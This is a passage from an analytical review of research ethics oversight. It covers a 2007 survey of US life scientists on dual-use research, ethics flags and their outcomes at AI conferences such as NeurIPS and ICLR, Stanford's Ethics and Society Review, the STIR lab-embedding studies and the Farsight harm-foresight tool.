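| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% | Procedures or release |

Respondents could give more than one of the three project-level answers, so between 69 and 176 people (4% to 10% of those who answered) had dropped or avoided some line of work. The list of answers did not include a change of method, such as switching to a safer strain of a microbe, so the survey may have missed people who kept their project but made it less dangerous.

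Of the scientists who considered their current work dual-use, 38% had changed something, compared with 11% of the rest. Scientists in industry and government were more likely than academics to have made a change. But most respondents didn't consider their work dual-use, so that group still made up the majority of those who reported a change. Some of them may have abandoned risky work and so no longer counted themselves as doing it. Others may have been cautious about research that posed little danger.

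The figures surprised most of the committee that oversaw the analysis. At a 2008 biosecurity meeting in Budapest, 43 of 59 people polled had guessed that fewer than ten US life scientists had taken such steps. The best-known figure until then came from the American Society for Microbiology, whose journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use research. Only four had been modified, but that count left out anything scientists did before submitting.

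### Concern without a rule

The US government had no mandatory DURC policy for these scientists to comply with. An advisory board had proposed a framework in June 2007, and officials were still considering it when the report came out. In the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the committee stressed that scientists had acted "even in the absence of guidelines or mandatory regulations". The 15% therefore measures concern about misuse, not how well a mandatory review would work.

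Some of the 72 people who avoided collaborators may have been following US law. It already barred nationals of countries that the government had designated as supporting terrorism from access to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories and cleared people may hold. In an earlier and much smaller survey that the committee cites, all 28 scientists had given up at least one project involving a select agent in response to the new, binding regulations. In the 2007 survey, only 24% of those who had worked with select agents reported any change out of concern about misuse.

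Ronald Atlas, the biologist who chaired the committee, said its results might mean that scientists were responding responsibly to the risk of misuse, but that some might be overreacting, "for example by breaking collaborations and excluding foreigners from their laboratories". The National Academy of Sciences published his remarks in *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009).

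Some of the written comments support the second reading. One respondent called access for foreign students and researchers "the largest threat". The committee found such comments disturbing and thought they might help explain the avoided collaborations, but the survey did not ask which colleagues people had avoided or why. It also did not ask what the 69 cancelled projects were, so a scientist who dropped an experiment to make a virus more dangerous would have ticked the same box as one who dropped a harmless vaccine study. Each reading is probably true of some respondents, but the data can't show how many.

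### How far to trust the answers

About 80% of the people invited to take the 2007 survey did not respond. The National Research Council committee warned in its methods chapter, *Approach*, that the results could suggest hypotheses but not settle them. AAAS had email addresses for only about 24,000 of its nearly 65,000 members in the life sciences, so the rest could not take part. It had also separated names from responses to protect anonymity, so the committee could not compare people who responded with those who did not.

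The survey seems to have attracted people with a particular interest in its topic. A quarter of respondents had worked with select agents, whereas the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of working US life scientists could legally do so at the time. Some of the gap may come from older work or from confusion about what the term covers. But if people close to dangerous research were more likely to reply, the 15% is too high for life scientists in general. If none of the people who didn't respond had changed anything, the share among the 9,716 people with working email addresses would be only 2.7%, which is still far more people than the Budapest audience expected.

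A smaller survey found less change. Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences*, questioned 47 people at US national laboratories, half of whom considered their current work dual-use. Few had changed how they conducted or managed research in the previous two years, and some of those few had only limited their conversations. The 2007 survey set no time limit, which may explain part of the difference. Staff at national laboratories may also have already been used to security precautions.

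Participants' wish to look responsible could also have raised the numbers. Do and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their interviews, where participants discussed a sensitive subject with other researchers. The 2007 survey was anonymous, which should have reduced this risk, but its respondents may have had another motive to report restraint. Most preferred scientists to govern themselves, and only 26% wanted more federal oversight. Evidence that scientists were already restraining themselves would have helped their case against new regulation.

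None of these studies had a comparison group. The 2007 survey partly made up for this by asking only about changes that scientists had made because of fears of bioterrorism. But this relied on respondents to identify the cause, and people aren't always good judges of their own reasons. A scientist who left a field in 2003 because of concern about misuse, paperwork and a better job offer may remember only the concern about misuse.

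### Where AI and biology agree

In both fields, researchers accept responsibility more readily than they act on it. Eighty-seven per cent of the life scientists said the scientist in charge of a project should be the first to assess its potential for misuse. Yet 62% of those who considered their work dual-use had made none of the nine changes. Some may have had good reason, because dual-use research can be valuable and safe enough to continue. The computer scientists' inaction is harder to defend on those grounds, because they said they had not looked for possible harms.

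Researchers in both fields also changed course without any formal review. Life scientists more often decided against a project than modified a manuscript, and computer scientists dropped ideas after complaints or a talk with an adviser. The main difference is that the life scientists were thinking about one specific danger, a few years after the anthrax mailings in the United States, while NeurIPS authors had to imagine any possible effect on society. Some NeurIPS authors told Abuhamad and Rheault that they didn't feel qualified.

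Researchers in both fields had trouble recognising when a concern applied to their own work. Thirty per cent of the life scientists whose work fell into one of the seven categories did not consider it dual-use. Many of the computer scientists thought their work did not need scrutiny yet because misuse was too unlikely, but none could say at what stage it would need it.

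## What happened to papers that reviewers flagged

An ethics flag is a reviewer's written, dated objection to a specific paper. If a later version of the paper exists, anyone can compare it with the earlier one to see whether the authors addressed the objection, without relying on their own account. Conferences have also published some of their decisions on flagged papers.

### What the conferences decided

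In 2020, NeurIPS consulted its 22 ethics reviewers only about the 13 flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews. Prunkl and colleagues report that the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the broader impact section or removed problematic datasets, but they don't say what happened to the other two. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes the chairs' account. Its author could not tell what criteria the chairs had used, and warned against rejecting papers because one dislikes their results or research questions.

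In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even those unlikely to be accepted, to educate authors. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). The chairs accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight eventually received final acceptance. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the required changes in time. In a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, reviewers flagged ten papers and the conference rejected one, partly for ethical reasons.

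NAACL, a large NLP conference, had a higher flag rate in 2021, when reviewers flagged 156 of 1,967 papers (8%). The ethics chairs removed papers that had been flagged by mistake or without explanation and passed the remaining 113 to their committee. The chairs made recommendations only on the 30 papers that still had a good chance of acceptance on technical grounds. They recommended accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four.

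The program chairs, not the reviewers, made the final decisions. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the chairs conditionally accepted seven papers, then accepted six and rejected one. Most of the conditions asked for clarification, for example about IRB procedures or whether the authors had followed a website's terms of service. Some of the other papers recommended for conditional acceptance may have been rejected on technical grounds.

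At NeurIPS 2022, the datasets track again produced the more serious cases. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 81 flagged papers in that track, 31 of them with confirmed ethical issues. The ethics chairs judged two of the 31 to be minor and 25 serious, but they recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only for the remaining four, which they considered severe.

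ICLR's program chairs screened 190 flagged papers in 2023, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. The conference prioritized papers whose average score was above 4.5 out of 10. It accepted five with ethical conditions attached, accepted others once the authors had clarified the point in question, and rejected the rest on technical grounds.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Outcome on ethical grounds |
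|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 that also had strong technical reviews | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 of 1,967 | 7 accepted on conditions, 1 of which was later rejected |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 | 4 recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 accepted on conditions |
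| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 502 of 13,321 | Not given |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 of 19,525 | Not given |

The more recent counts don't show what happened to the flagged papers. NeurIPS reported 502 flagged papers in 2023, or 3.8% of submissions, down from 4.4% in 2022. The organisers took the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but in 2023 they also began requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific concern, which probably discouraged careless flags. If we exclude the 80 main-track papers that reviewers flagged in 2022 without naming a concern, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% to 3.2%.

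NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) covers 21,575 main-track submissions but gives no ethics figures. Nishi and colleagues counted 1,100 flagged papers at ICLR 2026, which is 5.6% of the 19,525 valid submissions reported by ICLR (2026).

Large AI conferences may not have enough ethics reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions and 56 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each. If ICML's reviewers did the same, and each flagged paper needed two of them, they could cover 140 papers, or 0.6% of submissions.

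### False alarms and missed papers

Flags are a rough guide to which papers have ethical problems. At NeurIPS 2021, 97% of flagged papers had been flagged by only one reviewer. To test consistency, the conference also had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. According to Bengio and colleagues, one committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the lists overlapped more than chance would predict, but still only slightly.

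The ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. Two of them assessed each of 202 flagged papers, and the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give imply that both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of the papers and that they split on about 26%. Some of the original reviewers had flagged papers they didn't like, for instance because the results were poorly presented. Others had used the flag to report plagiarism, which the ethics reviewers did not handle.

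Luccioni and colleagues found similar problems a year later, when 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue. In both years, the organisers also searched submissions for keywords such as "surveillance" and found problematic papers that no reviewer had flagged. We therefore can't tell from the number of flags how many papers needed to change, and some authors who ignored a flag may have been right to do so.

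### What the ethics reviewers asked for

Ethics reviewers often made modest requests even when a flag was well-founded. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in 64 reviews and removing something in only six. In 49 reviews, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked authors to take steps to reduce one, which could also mean discussing it in more depth. One reviewer raised two concerns and told the authors that they did not have to "fix" them, but should be able to explain how they affected the model's value.

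Most of the requests concerned the text or the documentation, but some of the suggested removals would have changed the research itself. One ethics reviewer wanted authors to drop experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Another asked a team to stop using a dataset of 80 million small images that its creators had withdrawn. Additions could also take real work. For example, one reviewer asked how well a method performed on different kinds of faces.

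In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer said the problem affected the whole subfield, and sometimes treated this as a reason for leniency. One reviewer wrote that the use of two questionable image datasets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Many authors had made the same argument in their impact statements.

Authors replied to suggestions in 56 of the 96 reviews, and each time they were open to adopting at least part of what was suggested. But NeurIPS checked whether they had followed a recommendation only if it had made that a condition of acceptance. Liu and colleagues also could not see the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers, because NeurIPS did not publish them. Those papers had no final NeurIPS version, so any changes would have appeared in versions submitted elsewhere.

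### Following rejected papers to their next version

Nishi and colleagues studied such later versions in September 2026. They used ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with 185,194 reviews. At least one reviewer had flagged 2,498 of the submissions, a count that starts in 2022 because the 2021 data did not include flags. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn.

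Nishi and colleagues then tried to find out where those 1,857 papers had gone. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract, co-authors or scope before resubmitting it, so a search for the original title would miss many. The team instead searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity of title, overlap in authors and abstract, and year of publication. They kept 601 top matches, read each pair of papers and accepted 446, or 24% of the 1,857, as resubmissions of the same project.

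For each pair, they located the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and sorted the result into one of five categories.

| What changed | Papers | Share | Level of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% | No change |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% | Wording |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% | Procedures or release |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% | Methods |
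| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% | Methods |

The authors left the research unchanged in 370 of the 446 cases (83%). In the other 76 (17%), they made changes such as obtaining consent or IRB review, removing identifying details, restricting access to data or adding a safety evaluation.

Sixty-two of those 76 papers involved a change of methods, which is more than one might expect so late in a project, but the category is broad. An extra test for leaked data counts, as would a completely new dataset. Nishi and colleagues do not say how many of the changes were large. They also could not observe whether researchers switched projects, because a paper counted as a resubmission only if the project was the same.

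With 446 papers, sampling error alone would put the true share for traceable papers between about 14% and 21%. Coding errors are harder to estimate. Four researchers coded by hand and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they did not report how often they agreed.

False alarms matter more. At NeurIPS 2021, two ethics reviewers concluded that the flags on about 35% of flagged papers had no basis. If the same was true of ICLR's 446 flags, only 290 papers had a real problem to fix. The 76 changes would then amount to 26% of those, assuming that none were made in response to a baseless flag. ICLR's flags may be more or less accurate than NeurIPS's, but some of the 217 unchanged papers probably needed no change. Even at 26%, most papers with a real problem would have kept the same methods and procedures.

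### What authors promised and what they kept

To find out why so little changed, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, which they chose to cover different situations rather than to be representative. The research seemed to have changed after the flag in 11 papers and had not changed in eight. In the other six, the authors had already been following the relevant practice. Comparing versions of a paper can therefore mislead, because a paper that first mentions consent in its second version may describe consent that the authors obtained at the start.

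Authors often replied to the ethical criticism at length in the rebuttal, the written exchange in which they answer reviewers before scores are final. Many made partial concessions there but left them out of the version they later submitted elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues explain this by incentives. A concession in the rebuttal may win a better score, but after a rejection the original reviewers have no further say, and the next conference will usually assign new ones, who may never notice the problem.

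This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nishi and colleagues do not say how many of the 25 cases involved a dropped concession. Some authors may have meant what they wrote but later run out of time, or cut the passage to fit another conference's page limit. Reviewers aren't always sincere either. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private.

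The case histories also suggest a simpler reason for inaction. Authors who want their next submission to succeed will sensibly work on whatever lowered their scores most. In most of the cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave the paper a 6, while those who had not flagged it gave it a 4 or 5. Several authors also treated the ethical concern as a dispute about their field's conventions, and so saw no reason to change the research.

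Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to be interviewed, describing the study neutrally. Three agreed, too few to represent the researchers who wrote 1,857 papers. The first participant said that revisions between submissions were "mostly metric based", such as an extra table, and that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". This person gave little weight to reviewers who repeated objections to text that the authors had already changed. The third participant had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

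The second participant's team removed a part of the paper that reviewers had focused on, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The participant accepted several of the concerns as "fair points" but thought the main criticism was about presentation, and called peer review "really about an editorial process". The extra annotation was a substantial piece of new research, so authors can make late changes when they think it will help.

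### The 1,411 papers that nobody traced

The 17% figure applies only to the papers that Nishi and colleagues could trace. They found no confirmed resubmission for the other 1,411, and the overall rate of change depends heavily on what happened to those. If none of them changed and no author dropped a project because of the flag, the 76 known changes would make up 4% of all 1,857 papers. If researchers abandoned all 1,411 projects because of the flag, counting those as changes would raise the share to 80%.

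| Share of untraced papers that changed, or that authors dropped because of the flag | Share of all 1,857 papers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 17% | 17% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 80% |

The lower extreme is unlikely because the search was most likely to miss the papers that had changed most. If a team responds to a flag by collecting new data, adding a specialist co-author and changing the title, the new version is hard to match to the original. Some authors probably did abandon projects because of ethical criticism, as a few computer scientists told Do and colleagues they had done after complaints.

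The upper extreme is much less plausible. Researchers give up on rejected papers for many ordinary reasons. The results may be weak, or the student who did the work may have left. Other papers had not had time to reappear. Of the 2,498 flagged submissions, 1,100 (44%) were from 2026, and Nishi and colleagues published their study only months after ICLR finished selecting that year's papers. Half of the 1,857 papers could have changed or disappeared because of a flag only if 60% of the untraced ones did. Most of the untraced papers' reviewers were probably more concerned with technical problems, so the true figure is likely to be well below that.

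These calculations also leave out the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR accepted. Their authors may have been more willing to make changes because they could still lose their place at the conference.

### No comparison with unflagged papers

Nishi and colleagues did not follow any rejected papers without flags, so even the 4% is a minimum only for the share of papers that changed, not for the share that changed because of a flag. Authors revise rejected papers anyway, adding evaluations, tidying their data and obtaining approvals that a journal will ask for. If 12% of similar papers without a flag also gained a safety test or a consent procedure before their next submission, flags would explain at most five of the 17 percentage points. If the figure for unflagged papers were also 17%, there would be no sign that flags had any effect on resubmitted papers.

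A comparison group would also help show whether flags led authors to abandon projects. The search found no resubmission for 76% of the flagged papers. If it also found none for 76% of unflagged papers, there would be little reason to think that flags made authors give up. If the figure for unflagged papers were 70%, flags might explain the difference of six percentage points.

The closest comparison between flagged papers and other submissions comes from NeurIPS 2021. Bengio and colleagues report that authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions, and that the conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% overall. About 42 of the 265 flagged papers were accepted, whereas about 68 would have been at the overall rate. The chairs attributed only one main-track rejection to ethics. Flags may have hurt the other papers indirectly, by making reviewers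 less generous or discouraging authors. But reviewers also flagged papers they already disliked, and weak papers are more likely to be withdrawn or rejected even without a flag.

Reviewers' inconsistency could make a better study possible. If two similar papers use the same kind of face data and a reviewer flags only one, which paper gets flagged is partly luck. Researchers could match such pairs by topic, technical score and year, then follow both papers after rejection. ICLR's public records would already allow this.

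### Whether change outside the research is enough

A defender of ethics review could argue that it can do good even if the research stays the same. Nishi and colleagues partly agree, noting that authors may narrow their claims, explain limitations, document where their data came from or adopt a safer release plan. For example, a hospital that reads that a model works poorly for older patients can decide not to use it on them. Some of the 153 papers whose changes were mainly new wording may have helped readers in this way, but Nishi and colleagues did not assess how informative the new passages were.

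Safer release is a stronger example, but the 17% already includes it. Authors changed their procedures in 71 of the 446 resubmissions, and that category covers consent, oversight and governance as well as release and access to data. A safer release can prevent more harm than a better experiment, which is a reason to value some of those 71 changes more highly.

Filtering is harder to defend on this evidence. Conferences have rejected very few papers on ethical grounds, and ICLR makes even rejected papers public, with their authors' names, after review. At least 446 of the flagged papers that were not accepted there later appeared elsewhere. Rejection deprives researchers of prestige and an audience, which could discourage others from similar work, but none of these studies measured that effect.

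Conditional acceptance has a better record. It is a form of binding review, since authors who ignore a condition lose their place. NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, NAACL in 2021 and ICLR in 2023 used it for 27 papers in all. Of the 15 papers that NeurIPS and NAACL conditionally accepted in 2021, 14 made it into the conference. Compliance was easier than for many of the papers that Nishi and colleagues followed, because most of NAACL's conditions were only requests for clarification. But in 2020 NeurIPS had also required some authors to remove datasets, which changes the research itself.

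## Trials of review before the research begins

Conferences review finished papers, but a funder can set conditions before a team has hired anyone or collected any data. A few groups have questioned researchers at that stage or during the work, and have published what happened.

### How Stanford ties ethics to grant money

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to examine risks to society, which IRBs leave out. The ESR works in partnership with funders. The first, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the ESR process. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* with the founders, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein said they chose to work through funders because many AI projects need funding but never go before an IRB.

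In the process that Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*, applicants send a statement of at least a page with their grant proposal. In the first part, they set out the risks to the society their research is aimed at, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they name principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. A team developing a health algorithm might write that all such algorithms need an audit for racial bias, and then describe how it will collect the data for that audit. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

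The funder first judges scientific merit, then sends the review panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and another with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the ratings, which the researchers never see, to pick proposals for the whole panel to discuss. The panel then either clears a proposal or asks the researchers for a response.

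Researchers who have to respond do so through one of the chairs, by email or in a meeting, and the chair relays their answers to the panellists. The researchers can dispute a point or commit to a specific safeguard, and their written response becomes an addendum to the original statement. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* web page. The panel then sends its recommendation to the funder, which makes the decision.

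The Ethics and Society Review is only partly binding. Researchers can't get the grant without completing the review, but the funder may overrule the panel, and a team that loses the grant can apply elsewhere. The panel treats a negative recommendation as a last resort. It made none in its first year, although at least one member wanted to veto several projects.

The commitments the panel accepted varied a great deal. It asked a team building AI tutors for schools whose data it would use, how it would avoid replacing teachers, and whether software that learned to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to change its methods by designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present and testing it with diverse groups of students. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, and had recognised that oppressive employers could use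 them for surveillance. Its first response covered protecting research data but not what would happen once someone sold the technology. The panel accepted its later promise to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper, which mainly concerns wording.

### The first-year evaluation

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects (29%), three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned, but they offered a specific way to reduce a risk on only six.

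Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the version published in the journal PNAS, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for this figure. The published percentages imply 26 respondents, 15 of whom said yes. If one person from each of the 12 projects that did not respond had answered no, the share would have been 39%.

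Even 39% is more than twice the share of flagged ICLR papers whose methods or procedures changed before they reappeared elsewhere. But the ICLR figure comes from comparing two versions of each paper, whereas the Stanford figure rests on people's own judgment of an "influence" that could be slight. The share reporting influence was 67% among those who had to respond to the panel, so it must have been roughly half among those whose proposals passed at once, who had only written a statement and read some comments. Writing the statement may have had most of the effect, or some respondents may have overstated the influence of a process that had just cleared their funding.

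A firmer number comes from interviews with 16 grant holders from 15 projects. The interviewers belonged to neither the panel nor the funding programme's faculty. Four grant holders could name a concrete change they had made. One had rebuilt the project's main research question around privacy after what the interviewee called a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel. Another described significant changes. The other two had changed how they worked with local experts, or how they handled privacy and possible misuse. Six more said it was too early to identify a change but expected one, and five reported none. The last interviewee thought the panel's comments could have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

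Replacing the main research question is close to changing the project, which none of the evidence on impact statements has shown. But this is only one case, and the interviewee was still describing a plan ("we might flip our whole research approach").

Preparing for the review took little time. One engineer recalled that the Stanford team did not "want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel, so it planned to "spend two hours" thinking of bad uses for its technology. That is not far more time than NeurIPS authors spent on their impact statements in 2020, when most took less than two hours. But the Stanford team did this work before starting the research, and it knew that a panel with influence over its grant would read the result.

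Every respondent was willing to go through the ESR again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed immediately would do so only if required. The most common complaint was that the process gave too little guidance. A medical researcher wanted help with "figuring out how important a particular ethical concern is". An engineer who had answered the panel twice thought the questions would never change the research design and called the last round "busy work".

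Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. They did not measure anyone's attitudes or plans beforehand. A few participants had applied to this grant programme because of the ethics process, and they might have changed their designs anyway. Researchers who disliked the process may have applied for funding elsewhere, in which case the results do not include them.

### Growth since 2021

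By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for grants worth more than $67 million. These figures come from a letter to the US National Science Foundation signed by people who run the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). The letter also lists the most common risks in HAI projects.

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
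| Worsening of existing inequalities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Harm from errors in the tool or model | 34% |
| Exclusion of affected communities from design and use | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

These shares are much higher than those in a sample of NeurIPS statements from 2020, where 24% mentioned bias and 19% privacy. Two features of the ESR help explain the gap. Its staff code the panellists' comments as well as the researchers' statements, so a risk can count even if the researchers missed it. After the first year, the founders also added a list of common risks to the applicants' instructions. In the first year, without that list, 14 of the 35 seed-grant statements raised matters that belong to the IRB, such as the consent of research participants.

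The figures show how often someone identified a risk, but not how often a team reduced one. Stanford HAI doesn't say how many projects changed or how many proposals the panel declined to support. The letter describes one project in more detail.

A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, which could help chemists avoid making dangerous ones. While working through the sample risks in the ESR's template, the researchers realised that someone could also use the algorithm to find and develop toxic chemicals. They committed to publicising its intended uses and monitoring how people used it.

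The panel thought the tool would be too attractive to malicious users for these measures to be enough, and encouraged the team to go further. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, people in industry and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The letter cites a commentary by Shankar and Zare (2022), *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials*, for this conclusion. The team then voluntarily returned to the ESR for advice. The ESR had no ready answer either, and began to develop a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2024. According to an article by Hadly for HAI, the framework includes protocols for stopping a project when the risks outweigh the benefits.

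As the founders had hoped, the researchers used the template to identify a danger they had not seen, and the panel rejected an easy answer. But the safeguards in the letter were promises to change procedure and release. The letter contains no information on whether the team built the algorithm, who can use it or what the monitoring has found. The best-documented result is more guidance for other researchers.

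Nobody appears to have published a check on whether any ESR team kept its commitments. In 2021 the founders were arranging for researchers to include a brief update on their commitments in their annual reports to the funder. No evaluation seems to have been published since the first year, and there is no sign that another university has adopted the process, although the founders offered to share their materials. The review has grown within Stanford. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers have asked the board to look at projects outside the formal grant process, and CASBS, the Stanford research centre that administers the ESR, says a foundation has paid for the review's expansion.

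David Magnus, a bioethicist and co-founder, considered scale the biggest problem, because a panel that can read 40 proposals can't read 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that staff or junior researchers could clear the low-risk proposals, which would roughly halve the faculty's work. The European Union used a similar arrangement across its Horizon 2020 research programme. Every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure after the scientific evaluation, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants filled in a checklist. At the European Research Council, staff generally picked out the proposals that raised no immediate issue, and at least two outside experts examined those that needed a full screening.

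### Questions while the work is under way

Review at the proposal stage cannot catch every ethical problem. Huang and Wittmayer (2026) point out that many arise only after approval, as partnerships evolve and research has unplanned effects. They are writing about research done jointly with communities, but laboratory projects change course too. In Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), social scientists therefore joined laboratories and asked about decisions as they came up.

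Erik Fisher of Arizona State University led the project with money from the National Science Foundation. He had developed the method during 33 months in an engineering laboratory and wanted to know whether it would work elsewhere in less time. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes the original plan, in which ten doctoral students would each spend time in two comparable laboratories in different places. The project grew to 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience. Each study was meant to last 12 weeks.

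The social scientist uses a set of questions called the decision protocol. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, set out the four things the researcher names: an upcoming decision, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes. For example, an engineer choosing a coating for a sensor might start with cost and durability. If asked who else the choice could affect, the engineer might add the people who will dispose of the sensor, and then look at a less toxic coating. The social scientist is supposed to draw out such thoughts without suggesting any. Researchers decide for themselves whether to change anything.

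According to Fisher's final report, available on the grants database Grantome, laboratory researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the 30 studies. In 83% they deliberated more about values, and in 66% they adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research. Very few studies of ethics review have measured such changes to the work itself.

The social scientists did not have to use the protocol, so Fisher could compare those who did with those who did not. His percentages imply the following counts.

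| Use of the decision protocol | Studies | Studies with practical adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| Not used to structure the discussions | 8 | 0 |

A split of 20 out of 22 against none out of eight is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the protocol caused the adjustments, because nobody assigned it at random. A laboratory whose members will discuss their decisions every week is probably more open to change than one whose members won't. The social scientists who used the protocol also had weekly notes on pending decisions, so they could more easily notice an adjustment and connect it with a conversation. Social scientists who worked in other ways could have missed similar changes.

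Not every adjustment was about harm. Fisher's two examples are a new approach to an experiment that had failed and a treatment process that became nearly 15 hours shorter. He presents these as evidence that reflecting on society can also make research more creative and efficient, which would make it easier to persuade laboratory directors to adopt the method. But the 66% then includes both changes that protect people and changes that save time, and the report does not separate them.

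The earlier annual report gives a better idea of the changes in thinking. One laboratory director told a visiting student, "We don't really make decisions around here." Social scientists often heard this at the start. Later, at the end of a protocol exercise, a participant in the same study said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Researchers who don't notice that they are choosing between options are unlikely to weigh the social effects of each. Noticing the choice may therefore be a necessary first step, though it does not in itself change the research.

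The method is still in use. Yaddanapudi and colleagues applied it to early-career scientists in a large German COVID-19 project. They recruited five people, one of whom left after five weeks for lack of time, and asked the remaining four the same interview questions before and after 12 weekly sessions. One participant first named the project's partners and collaborating companies as the people with a stake in the work, and by the end also included "just any kind of people in public spaces". The study records changes in behaviour as well as in awareness and attitudes. With four participants and no comparison group, it can illustrate how such changes develop but not show how common they are. After 12 weeks of discussing the social side of their work, participants would also have had a good idea of what the interviewer hoped to hear, which could have influenced their answers.

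### A controlled test of a tool for foreseeing harm

*Farsight* (2024) describes a much more tightly controlled experiment on a narrower outcome. Farsight is a program for people who build AI applications by writing prompts for a language model. It shows them news reports of past AI failures related to their prompt. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, who could be affected and how they might be harmed. Farsight's users can edit these suggestions and add their own.

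The experiment involved 42 people at Google, half of them software engineers and only four of them AI researchers. Each first spent ten minutes listing possible harms of a tool that shortens emails. They then worked on a second application, software that detects abusive text, using one of three aids: the full program, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined two existing resources. The experimenters assigned the aids at random, within the limits of participants' schedules. Finally, participants spent ten minutes listing the harms of an article summariser without any help. The experimenters measured the difference between the first list and the last.

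| Help received | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

Both increases were statistically significant. The experimenters compared each group with its own starting point, not with the other groups. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the increases, though, because the people who used the guide had just as much practice and didn't improve. In the recordings, most participants began by thinking about technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After using the tools, more of them started with the people who might use the product and the situations they would use it in, which may be how the tools helped. The written guide produced some of this shift too.

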